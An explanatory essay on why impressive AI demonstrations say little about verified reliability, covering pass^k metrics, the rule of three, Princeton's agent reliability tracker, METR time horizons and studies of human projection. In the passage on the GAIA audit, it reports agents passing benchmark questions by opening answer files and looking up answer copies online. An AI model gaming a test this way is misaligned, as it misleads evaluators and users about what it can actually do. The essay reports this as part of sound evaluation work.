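# How impressive demonstrations draw AI into tasks where its reliability has not been verified

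## Demonstrations, reliability and the gap between them

People often judge an AI system by an impressive performance, then give it work on which nobody has measured how often it fails. Suppose a clinic is considering an AI note-taker, a program that listens to a consultation and writes the entry for the medical record. The vendor demonstrates it on one ten-minute visit. The note is perfect, and the doctors watching are tired of typing up notes in the evening, so the clinic buys the program for every consultation. Auditors in Ontario have examined real note-takers of this kind.

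The perfect note was a **demonstration**, which is any display of success that shapes what people believe about a system. Staged demos, exam scores, famous results and a user's own first good answers all count. The note established a **capability**, something the system can do at least some of the time. The clinic also needs **reliability**, which is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds at a defined task under the conditions of real use, and how bad its failures are. One good note doesn't show what happens when the patient mumbles, when a daughter interprets for her father, or when the doctor changes a dose halfway through the visit.

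### What a claim of reliability contains

Engineers defined reliability long before there were language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes the definition from the dependability standards: the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. "As required" obliges somebody to decide what counts as a failure. "Under given conditions" ties the claim to a particular use, so that two customers of the same program can face different reliability. For the simplest case Zhao writes the probability of failure as a weighted sum, here in slightly simplified notation:

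$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x P_{op}(x)\,F(x)$$

Here *x* ranges over the demands that users make, *P*<sub>op</sub>(*x*) is the share of use that each demand accounts for (the "operational profile"), and *F*(*x*) is 1 if the system fails on that demand and 0 if it does not. For whole classes of demand, *F* is the failure rate within the class. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the note-taker gets the notes wrong for 1 in 100 ordinary visits and 1 in 5 visits with an interpreter. A clinic that uses an interpreter in 1 visit out of 20 will get about 2 bad notes per 100 visits, while a clinic that uses one in half its visits will get 10 or 11, even if both saw the same flawless demo. The same arithmetic applies to any system that fails more often on some kinds of demand than on others.

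Benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, are more careful demonstrations, but they have the same limitation, because a score summarises behaviour only on the chosen tasks. Zhao accepts that a score can support a claim about how a system will perform in use if the tasks resemble that use or someone argues explicitly for the connection. Many benchmarks consist of hard, curated problems because their designers want to expose weaknesses. That is a sensible aim, but it makes the scores a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user will meet a failure.

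A single embarrassing failure is also weak evidence about reliability. Zhao cites an old study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. A program with a hundred such faults would fail a tenth as often as a program with one fault that causes a failure every five years. Like the clinic, someone who writes off an AI system after one silly answer is judging its reliability on weak evidence.

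Failure rates alone don't fully describe reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) study **agents**, AI systems that take actions through tools, such as issuing a refund, as well as producing text. Drawing on the practices of aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, they divide reliability into four dimensions, split into twelve metrics. Consistency is whether repeated runs of the same task give the same result. Robustness is whether performance holds up when a request is reworded or a tool times out. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence tracks its success, and safety is whether the damage stays limited when it fails. Two agents can have the same average success rate while one always fails on the same kind of request, which staff can learn to route elsewhere, and the other fails at random. "A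 highly capable system can be unreliable," they write, and a less capable one can be highly reliable within its range.

Zhao and Rabanser's group disagree about whether reliability includes the severity of harm. Zhao treats safety as a separate property that needs its own analysis. Rabanser and colleagues count limits on the severity of failures as part of reliability, but leave them out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. The broader definition is more useful for deployment decisions, since the buyer has to deal with both how often the system fails and how much damage it does.

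The **stakes** of a task are how much harm a failure would do, who would suffer it, and whether anyone could undo it. A misspelt street name and a wrong dose each count as one error in a note, but the wrong dose could seriously harm a patient. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, with most benign and some catastrophic. A long run of trivial errors is therefore a poor guide to how severe the worst failure could be.

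**Verified reliability** is reliability that someone has measured on representative cases of the task, with the uncertainty stated. For the clinic, this would mean having a competent person compare each note from a sample of its own visits with the recording, and reporting the result as a range. The tested system also has to be the one in use. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on consumer devices, notes that the little public evidence on such models usually concerns the configuration a vendor benchmarks, which differs from the only one developers can ship.

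A **deployment gate** is a rule that a system may not take on a task, or work with less checking, until specified evidence is available. The clinic had no such rule, and it ordered the system based on a good impression.

### From impression to unseen error

A loop may follow the purchase. The demonstration impresses people, so they believe the system is competent in general and adopt it. Then they give it more work. The note-taker begins to draft referral letters, and later to propose changes to prescriptions. This is **scope expansion**, a move from the task for which people adopted a system to others, usually with higher stakes. Meanwhile the doctors, who read every line in the first week, skim by the third month. Errors now go unnoticed, or come to light only half a year later when a patient turns up with the wrong tablets. Until then the record looks clean and serves as another demonstration,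 so the loop can start again with a stronger belief.

Each step in this account is a separate empirical claim that could be false even if the others are true. Doctors might admire the note but still trust the program only with notes. A clinic might buy it because of the price or a staff shortage, even if nobody was impressed. Managers might expand its use only after measuring its errors. Some errors are discovered immediately because a pharmacist calls about them.

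Checking AI output less is not necessarily a mistake. If the measured error rate is low and the errors are small, reading every line wastes a doctor's time. **Over-reliance** means acting on AI output without the checking that its error rate calls for, so identifying it requires knowing the error rate as well as the amount of checking. An organisation can also make the opposite mistake by rejecting a system that would make fewer errors than its exhausted staff. Each link between demonstrations and over-reliance needs its own evidence. For example, evidence that people overrate a fluent system does not show that they later stop checking it.

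The step from impression to belief has the longest history. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that picked keywords out of a typed sentence and turned them into a psychotherapist's questions. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that he had wanted a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret such exchanges. The extent to which people misinterpreted them startled him. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) quotes his recollection that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, still began conversing with it. The habit of reading understanding into a computer's words later became known as the "ELIZA effect".

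### Strong systems with unknown failure rates

Unlike ELIZA, the AI systems of December 2026 have substantial ability behind the impression they make. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In September another Anthropic model had written a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the blog post *FLT* (Xena, 2026), this proof completed a list of 100 such challenges that had served as a benchmark for 20 years. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts the output at 13 million lines in 11 days. The earlier formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took people about 20 work-years.

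The gap between demonstration and reliability now involves strong systems, rather than weak ones that fool people, and nobody knows how often these systems fail on a given task. A person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could probably also be trusted to process an invoice, but The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that this kind of inference, from one skill to similar ones, often works for humans and breaks down for AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) likewise called AI capabilities "jagged" because leading systems excelled at some difficult tasks but stumbled on simpler ones, such as counting the objects in an image. Such examples go out of date quickly, but predicting the next one has remained difficult.

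There is some evidence that reliability catches up as capability grows. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) posed the same questions in several wordings and measured both the share that a model got right in at least one wording and the share that it got right in all of them. The first is close to capability as defined above, and the second is closer to reliability. Ordinary accuracy, measured on the original wording, fell short of the at-least-one figure, but by less in the strongest models than in middling ones. But the all-wordings figure was consistently below ordinary accuracy. A buyer can reasonably expect a better model to be more reliable, but would still have to measure by how much.

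### Why one proof is enough

The Riemann proof is a demonstration as well, and in its case a single success settles the matter. Nobody had to ask how often Claude gets proofs wrong. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared a day after the release and certified the result on four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
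2. The code, all 17 million lines of it, compiles. Dozens of people reported doing this.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several independently written checkers accepted it, and two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

All this happened without a human-readable paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres also relays an account of the months of repeated, expert-guided work behind the result. Any failed attempts in those months added work to the search but don't make the finished proof less reliable, because a checker rejects bad proofs before anyone relies on them. On the same day, another mathematician posted a colleague's 940-page human-written draft on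 the same hypothesis. Readers reported problems within hours, but a lack of such reports would have done little to settle whether the draft was correct.

Even in mathematics, readers can take "checked in Lean" to mean more than it does. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but are false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. He also went through a large release of AI-generated mathematics by OpenAI and found that, of the 290 results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader in a hurry could easily assume so. The checkers can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts a spike in bugs found in Lean's core and in other checkers during 2026, and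 describes his own work on a checker that is itself formally verified. People now have much less to check, but they still have to make sure of the statement and the tools.

Zhao uses "oracle", a software engineering term, for the procedure that decides whether an output has failed. A proof has an oracle that is automatic, strict and available before anyone acts. Legal briefs, medical notes and refunds have only partial oracles. A database can confirm that a cited case exists, but a lawyer must judge whether it supports the argument. Software can flag a drug name that is not in the formulary, but it cannot detect that the patient mentioned on her way out that she had stopped taking the drug. A payment system records that the money was sent, but not whether the customer was owed it.

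Having a second AI model review the first is the obvious substitute for a formal check in Lean, and it may well help. But Lean's check is far more stringent than asking another model whether an argument looks convincing, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. The reviewing model has its own error rate, which somebody would have to measure.

For some tasks, reliability is hard to verify partly because the correct answer is itself subjective, and not only because a tool is missing. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that more information could remove, as further tests can in a medical diagnosis, from uncertainty that remains because correctness depends on subjective factors with no fixed value. A medical note raises both kinds of question. The dose is a matter of fact, but two good doctors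 will differ on whether the patient's worry about her job belongs in the record. They would have to agree on an answer before anyone could count that kind of failure.

This difference also affects which successes the public hears about. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, the most spectacular results will keep coming from tasks with an automatic checker, where bad attempts do little harm and one good attempt is enough. Clinic staff who read about these results are learning about work quite unlike their own, where even the bad notes go into patients' records.

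## What a few successful runs can and cannot prove

Suppose an AI agent that rebooks flights succeeds in 70% of its attempts. Before a meeting with an airline, the vendor records five runs and keeps the best one. The chance that all five fail is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, so the vendor will have a success to show 99.8% of the time. The airline cares more about how often five customers in a row would get their new flights, and the chance of that is 0.7⁵, or 16.8%.

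These two numbers are pass@5 and pass^5. **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and **pass^k** is the chance that all *k* do. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

Researchers first used pass@k to score models that write computer programs. It suits that task because tests can pick out a program that works, and nobody needs to use the others. Lean checked the Riemann proof in the same way. A customer whose booking goes wrong on the first attempt has no such protection, so in 2024 Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k along with τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), which has a similar flight-rebooking example, treats pass^k as "the true measure of production readiness" for agents that work without a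 human in the loop. That goes a bit far, because any imperfect system scores badly at a large enough *k*. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of succeeding in all of 1,000 runs. The measure is useful when *k* corresponds to something in the task, such as the number of steps that must all go right.

Selection also reduces how much a viewer can learn from a recording. An agent that succeeds only 30% of the time will still produce at least one success in five attempts 83% of the time, so the 70% agent is only 1.2 times as likely to yield a successful recording. With a single unselected run, the 70% agent would be 2.3 times as likely to succeed, and it would be about 69 times as likely to succeed in five unselected runs in a row. The viewer can't tell the first two cases apart, because both show the same flawless rebooking.

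The formulas assume that all tasks are equally hard, which is rarely true. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), an October test of multi-stage analytical work, allowed three attempts at each task. On one group of 48 tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash solved 15 on every attempt, 11 on some attempts and 22 on none, giving a pass@3 of 0.542 and a pass^3 of 0.312. If the tasks had been equally hard, the same pass^3 would have come with a pass@3 of about 0.97. A live demo with no retakes prevents a presenter from choosing the best run, but a presenter who knows which 15 tasks are safe can still choose one of those and run the agent with little risk.

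Getting the same answer twice doesn't show that the answer is right, either, only that the system is stable on that question. On another group of 18 tasks, the same model failed every attempt. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over health records, separates cases that a system gets right on every run from cases where it repeats the same wrong verdict.

In practice nobody knows *p*, so testers estimate pass^k from *c* successes in *n* runs, and with few runs the choice of method matters a lot. *AgentWorld* (2026) takes all the ways of picking *k* runs from the *n* and counts the share that contain only successes:

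$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For 8 successes in 10 runs and *k* = 8, this gives 1/45, or 2.2%. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* uses (*c*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which gives 16.8% for the same runs. The first estimate is correct on average but varies widely, since a ninth success would have raised it to 20%. The second varies less but tends to be too high. *AgentWorld* interprets its 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but ten runs are too few to estimate that chance so precisely.

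### How much a flawless record rules out

Now suppose the vendor is scrupulous. It draws ten bookings at random, runs each once, reports every result, and all ten succeed. If the agent's true error rate is *e*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The higher the error rate, the less likely a flawless record becomes. By convention, the 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a flawless record would turn up only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 and solving for *e* gives

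$$e_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

| Flawless runs | Error rate still possible (95% upper limit) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The limit is an upper bound on the error rate, not an estimate of it. An agent with ten flawless runs may be excellent, but an agent that fails one time in four would also complete ten runs without a failure about 6% of the time, and a tester can't distinguish the two from the record alone. The 95% describes the method, meaning that a tester who always works this way will set the limit too low at most one time in 20. A test can still succeed after a single failure, but it needs more runs. Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes about 300 runs with no failure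 and about 470 with one.

All of this depends on the runs being a random sample of the work. Suppose the clinic with the AI note-taker uses an interpreter in 1 visit out of 20. A random sample of 300 visits will include about 15 with an interpreter. If all 300 notes are right, the limit is 1% for all the clinic's visits but 18% for the interpreted ones. If the vendor picked 300 easy visits, there is no limit for the hard ones.

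Repeated cases are a less obvious problem. Thirty runs might cover thirty different bookings, or ten bookings three times each. The second test gives more information about those ten bookings, but as evidence about the next customer's booking, it is closer to ten runs than thirty. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, a thousand runs on one booking provide only one observation.

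The count should also restart when the system changes. A provider may update the model, or the airline may edit the instructions or connect a new payment tool. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University note that even minor prompt changes can alter an agent's behaviour. Some of the old evidence probably carries over, but the formula doesn't measure how much.

Finally, an agent can pass a test without solving the task. The same group audited the software in which its agents ran GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need web browsing and file handling. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists three leaks the group found. The correct answers were in a file that the agent could open, file paths gave away the name of the benchmark, and in many cases the agent had gone straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The group has since fixed all three. A run in which an agent looks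 up the answer counts as a pass, but it doesn't show an employer whether the agent can handle questions whose answers aren't online.

### What the Princeton study measured

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency, robustness, predictability and safety in agents built on leading commercial models. Their early-2026 preprint covered 14 models. The version at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, covers 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026.

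The group tested each model on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, at three levels of difficulty. The second was 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The group left out the benchmark's other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. It ran every task five times and turned off the adjustable randomness in the models' outputs where the provider allowed it.

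The group then made the conditions worse in three ways:

- Another model, GPT-4o, rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.
- One tool call in five hit a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error, from which the agent could often recover by retrying.
- Dates, field names and other formats changed without any change in meaning.

After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

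The twelve metrics run from 0 to 1. For outcome consistency, let *T* be the number of tasks and p̂<sub>*t*</sub> the share of runs of task *t* that succeeded:

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \frac{(2\hat p_1-1)^2+(2\hat p_2-1)^2+\dots+(2\hat p_T-1)^2}{T}$$

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. If an agent grants the same refund in three runs and refuses it in two, the task scores 0.04. The formula in the preprint mistakenly gave zero to any task with mixed results. Four outside readers noticed the error, and the group corrected it for the final version.

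Robustness metrics are ratios. For reworded instructions,

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on reworded instructions}}{\text{accuracy on the originals}},\ 1\right)$$

so an agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

Predictability has two parts that are easy to confuse. **Calibration** is whether stated confidence matches the success rate, so that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. **Discrimination** is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The study measures it by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence:

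$$P_{\text{AUROC}} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the success has higher confidence}}{\text{all success–failure pairs}}$$

On this measure, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with safety reported separately.

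### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Accuracy climbed steadily across the 24 months of releases, while the overall reliability score rose only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker, as it stood on November 25, 2026, gave these ranges across the 15 agents:

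| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Calibration improved clearly in newer models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination improved slightly on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. The most accurate agent in the tracker, at 80.0%, had a discrimination score of 0.54, the joint lowest, so its confidence was nearly useless for finding its mistakes. The ICML version reports that all agents on τ-bench were badly overconfident, and that for most of them, keeping only the most confident answers worked no better than keeping a random selection.

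Agents handled broken tools well but reworded requests less consistently. From one run to the next, they tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

Part of that last finding may come from the metric, which counts repeated failure as consistency. A worse agent can therefore score higher. The least accurate agent in the tracker succeeded on 16.7% of its attempts and scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent with 71.1% accuracy scored 0.71.

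### How much the gap depends on the scoring

Whether the gain in reliability is small also depends on how it is measured. Reliability rises by only 0.18 from the bottom of the tracker to the top, but the shortfall from a perfect score drops by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13. The seven most accurate agents are all among the eight most reliable. So better models are more reliable, but by less than their accuracy would suggest.

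In *New Paper*, their blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99% was. Nobody yet has the data to show whether the trend will stay linear or slow down as they expect.

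A more basic objection is that users may care mostly about the total number of errors. Suppose agent A always succeeds on 60 kinds of request and always fails on 40 others, while agent B succeeds 90% of the time on every kind and fails at random. A gets a perfect consistency score and B about 0.64, yet B makes a quarter as many errors. Rabanser and colleagues consider agents like A far more manageable, but that is true only if staff can recognise the 40 bad kinds in advance. If they can't, B is better. The poor discrimination scores suggest that staff usually couldn't rely on the agent's own confidence to identify the bad kinds and would have to find the pattern themselves.

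*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) avoids part of this problem by defining reliability as reproducible success and measuring it with pass^k, so an agent gets no credit for failing consistently. On five runs, A would score 60% and B 59%. That is fairer to B, but it hides the difference between the two agents. It would be more useful to show buyers both the average success rate and the spread across tasks.

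The Princeton group accepts that perfect accuracy would make the other metrics unnecessary, since an agent that never fails is consistent and can be certain of everything. For agents that act alone where the stakes are high, the group says reliability stops being a separate problem at an accuracy somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. The tracker's best agent is at 80.0%.

The study's samples are small. By the rule of three, an agent that passed all 26 τ-bench tasks could still fail 11% of similar tasks, and running each task five times hardly changes that. The study used two benchmarks, each with a single software set-up around the model, and these cover little of what agents do at work. Its newest model is from May 2026, so it did not directly measure later systems such as GPT-6 Astra.

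A review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open peer review, raises further problems. Equal weights make little sense when a bank cares far more about harmful errors than about variable computing costs. If the metrics rise and fall together, the average counts the same property twice. An agent's self-reported confidence is a weak basis for measuring predictability, and an AI judge of unknown reliability graded the harm. Rabanser and colleagues reply that ordinary customers can't see these models' internal probabilities, so most of them can only ask the agent how confident it is. They also let users choose their own weights. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) replaces the combined score with a separate minimum for each metric, set before testing begins, so that a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. That seems the better design for deciding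 whether to deploy an agent.

### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long human experts take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do the tasks and records their times. It runs each model six times on every task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 80% horizon is the human time at which the same curve crosses 80%.

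The same model can look very different depending on the success rate required. For GPT-5 in August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A model that makes headlines for "two-hour tasks" therefore fails about half of them. If the curve held up to 99% success, GPT-5's horizon would be about half a minute.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the horizon at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year* thinks the two trends have begun to diverge in recent models, with no clear explanation.

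A model with a 50% success rate may still solve some tasks every time and others never. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. So its failures were partly predictable, at least to someone who had already tested it on the same tasks.

The horizons are less certain than headlines suggest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A curve fitted to longer tasks is also a poor guide to very short ones, which is a reason to distrust the half-minute figure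 above. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

Time horizons became harder to measure as models improved. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had nearly exhausted the supply of hard tasks. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable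 Tasks* (2026), some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse when the work called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

The tasks behind the horizons are also tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people graded the work as a whole. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that difference may be error in the extrapolation, which is not METR's own measurement. But a company that uses a benchmark horizon to decide which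 projects to give an agent should expect the agent to be reliable only on much shorter tasks.

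## How people judge an AI system from the answers they have seen

Few people run 300 trials before relying on an AI system. They see a handful of answers and guess how well it will answer other questions, and most of their practice at this comes from judging other people. **Human projection** is the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for AI. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) presents a theory of how projection affects the use of AI and tests it in two laboratory experiments and a field experiment with parents.

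### Hard successes and easy failures

In the theory, an observer sums up a performer's ability in a single number. The chance of success on a task rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The observer can learn more about ability from some results than from others. As a made-up example, suppose strong maths students solve 60% of hard problems and 98% of easy ones, while weak students solve 10% and 80%.

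| Result | Strong students | Weak students | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a hard problem | 60% | 10% | Strong, by 6 to 1 |
| Solves an easy problem | 98% | 80% | Strong, by 1.2 to 1 |
| Fails a hard problem | 40% | 90% | Weak, by 2.3 to 1 |
| Fails an easy problem | 2% | 20% | Weak, by 10 to 1 |

So a success on a hard problem is strong evidence of ability, and a failure on an easy one is strong evidence of its absence. This is sound reasoning about students, and examiners use similar models to score school tests. Projection comes in when the observer has to guess how hard a task is for an AI:

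$$\text{perceived AI difficulty} = \lambda \times \text{human difficulty} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{actual AI difficulty}$$

*λ* ranges from 0, for an observer who doesn't project at all, to 1, for one who judges what is difficult for the AI entirely by human standards.

To measure projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people did not predict their difficulty for AI. They gave 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests to adults and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, and it failed about a fifth of the problems at each level of difficulty for people. Then 911 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems. Their estimates averaged about 90% for the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, so they overestimated its performance on the easy ones and underestimated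 it on the hard ones.

Another group made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell twice as steeply with difficulty as the estimates for ChatGPT. But the most optimistic tenth of that group produced almost the same curve as the people judging ChatGPT. Those judging ChatGPT seem to have treated it much like a person who is good at maths.

Next, each participant saw one of ChatGPT's results on a different problem and could revise an estimate. In the researchers' regression, a success on a problem that most people fail raised the estimate by about 13 points more than a success on a problem that nearly everyone solves. A failure on an easy problem lowered the estimate by only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

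The estimate that participants revised was always about a hard problem, so this part of the study shows that success on a hard problem raises confidence about other hard problems, perhaps partly because the problems look alike. An employer who has watched an AI do something brilliant and assumes it can handle routine work is making a different inference, from hard tasks to easy ones. The second experiment comes closer to testing this inference.

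### From one good result to AI everywhere

Suppose a firm has easy tasks and hard tasks, and can give each kind to people or to an AI. It knows how well its people do, and it projects fully. Dreyfuss and Raux ask which arrangements can last. An arrangement is an equilibrium if it is the firm's best choice given its belief about the AI's ability, and if that belief is the one that best fits the results that the arrangement produces. Using the AI for one kind of task fails this test:

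1. The firm tries the AI on hard tasks only, and the AI beats the people.
2. The firm can explain this in only one way, which is that the AI has more ability than the people.
3. More ability means more success on every task. The firm therefore expects the AI to win on the easy tasks too, and hands them over.
4. Results now arrive from both kinds of task, but the firm still has only one number with which to explain them. If the best-fitting ability is above that of the people, the firm keeps the AI for everything. If it is below, the firm drops the AI altogether.

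The same thing happens if the firm starts with the easy tasks. Partial use is never an equilibrium, even when it would earn the firm the most. A firm that never tries the AI gets no evidence that could correct its pessimism, so using no AI is always an equilibrium.

In step 4, the firm can miss that the AI does worse than people on easy tasks because of how it interprets the results. In the experiment described below, people solve 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while the AI solves 66% of each. Suppose the firm fits these results with the logistic curve that is common in test scoring. The best-fitting ability level implies that the AI would solve 90% of the easy problems and 42% of the hard ones. Both figures are wrong, but they average to the correct 66%, and both are higher than people's success rates, so the firm concludes that it was right to use the AI for everything. A manager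 who kept a separate tally for each kind of task would avoid this mistake.

### Sixty decisions about maths problems

In the experiment, participants made 60 decisions, half about easy problems and half about hard ones. Each time they gave the problem to a person or to the AI, saw whether their choice succeeded, and earned a few cents if it did. At the end they decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind. The four possible arrangements had these expected success rates:

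| Final decision | Easy problems | Hard problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for hard problems only | 78% | 66% | 72% |
| AI for everything | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| People for everything | 78% | 23% | 50.5% |
| AI for easy problems only | 66% | 23% | 44.5% |

About half the participants saw an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others saw the same AI presented as a "black box" and described in neutral terms. After the 60 decisions, 34% of the Morgan group chose to use AI for everything, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best option was to use AI only for hard problems, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group chose.

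Most people found the best arrangement even with Morgan. The theorem that rules out partial use applies to an observer who projects fully, and many participants evidently didn't. The groups were also small, at 59 and 58 people, so the difference in over-adoption is about 11 people. In an earlier sample of 309, participants also chose AI for everything less often under the black-box description, but they did not choose the best arrangement more often, apparently because many misjudged which problems people found harder. The black-box description also lowered initial expectations, although the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

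In this experiment, using AI for everything lost only 6 points on average and beat using people for everything by more than 15, so trusting the AI too widely worked better than refusing it. But the whole loss came from the easy problems, where the failure rate rose from 22% to 34%. That could matter a great deal at work, where easy tasks can have high stakes. For example, any nurse can copy a dose from one form to another, but a mistake can harm the patient.

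### Strange errors and late adoption

Projection can also drive people away from a good system. The parenting website ParentData has a chatbot called Dewey, which matches each question to a prepared answer that people have checked. Dewey sometimes misreads a question and gives a good answer to a different one. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless, but the mistake is understandable. Advice on the best brand of baby food is equally useless, and hardly anyone would make that mistake.

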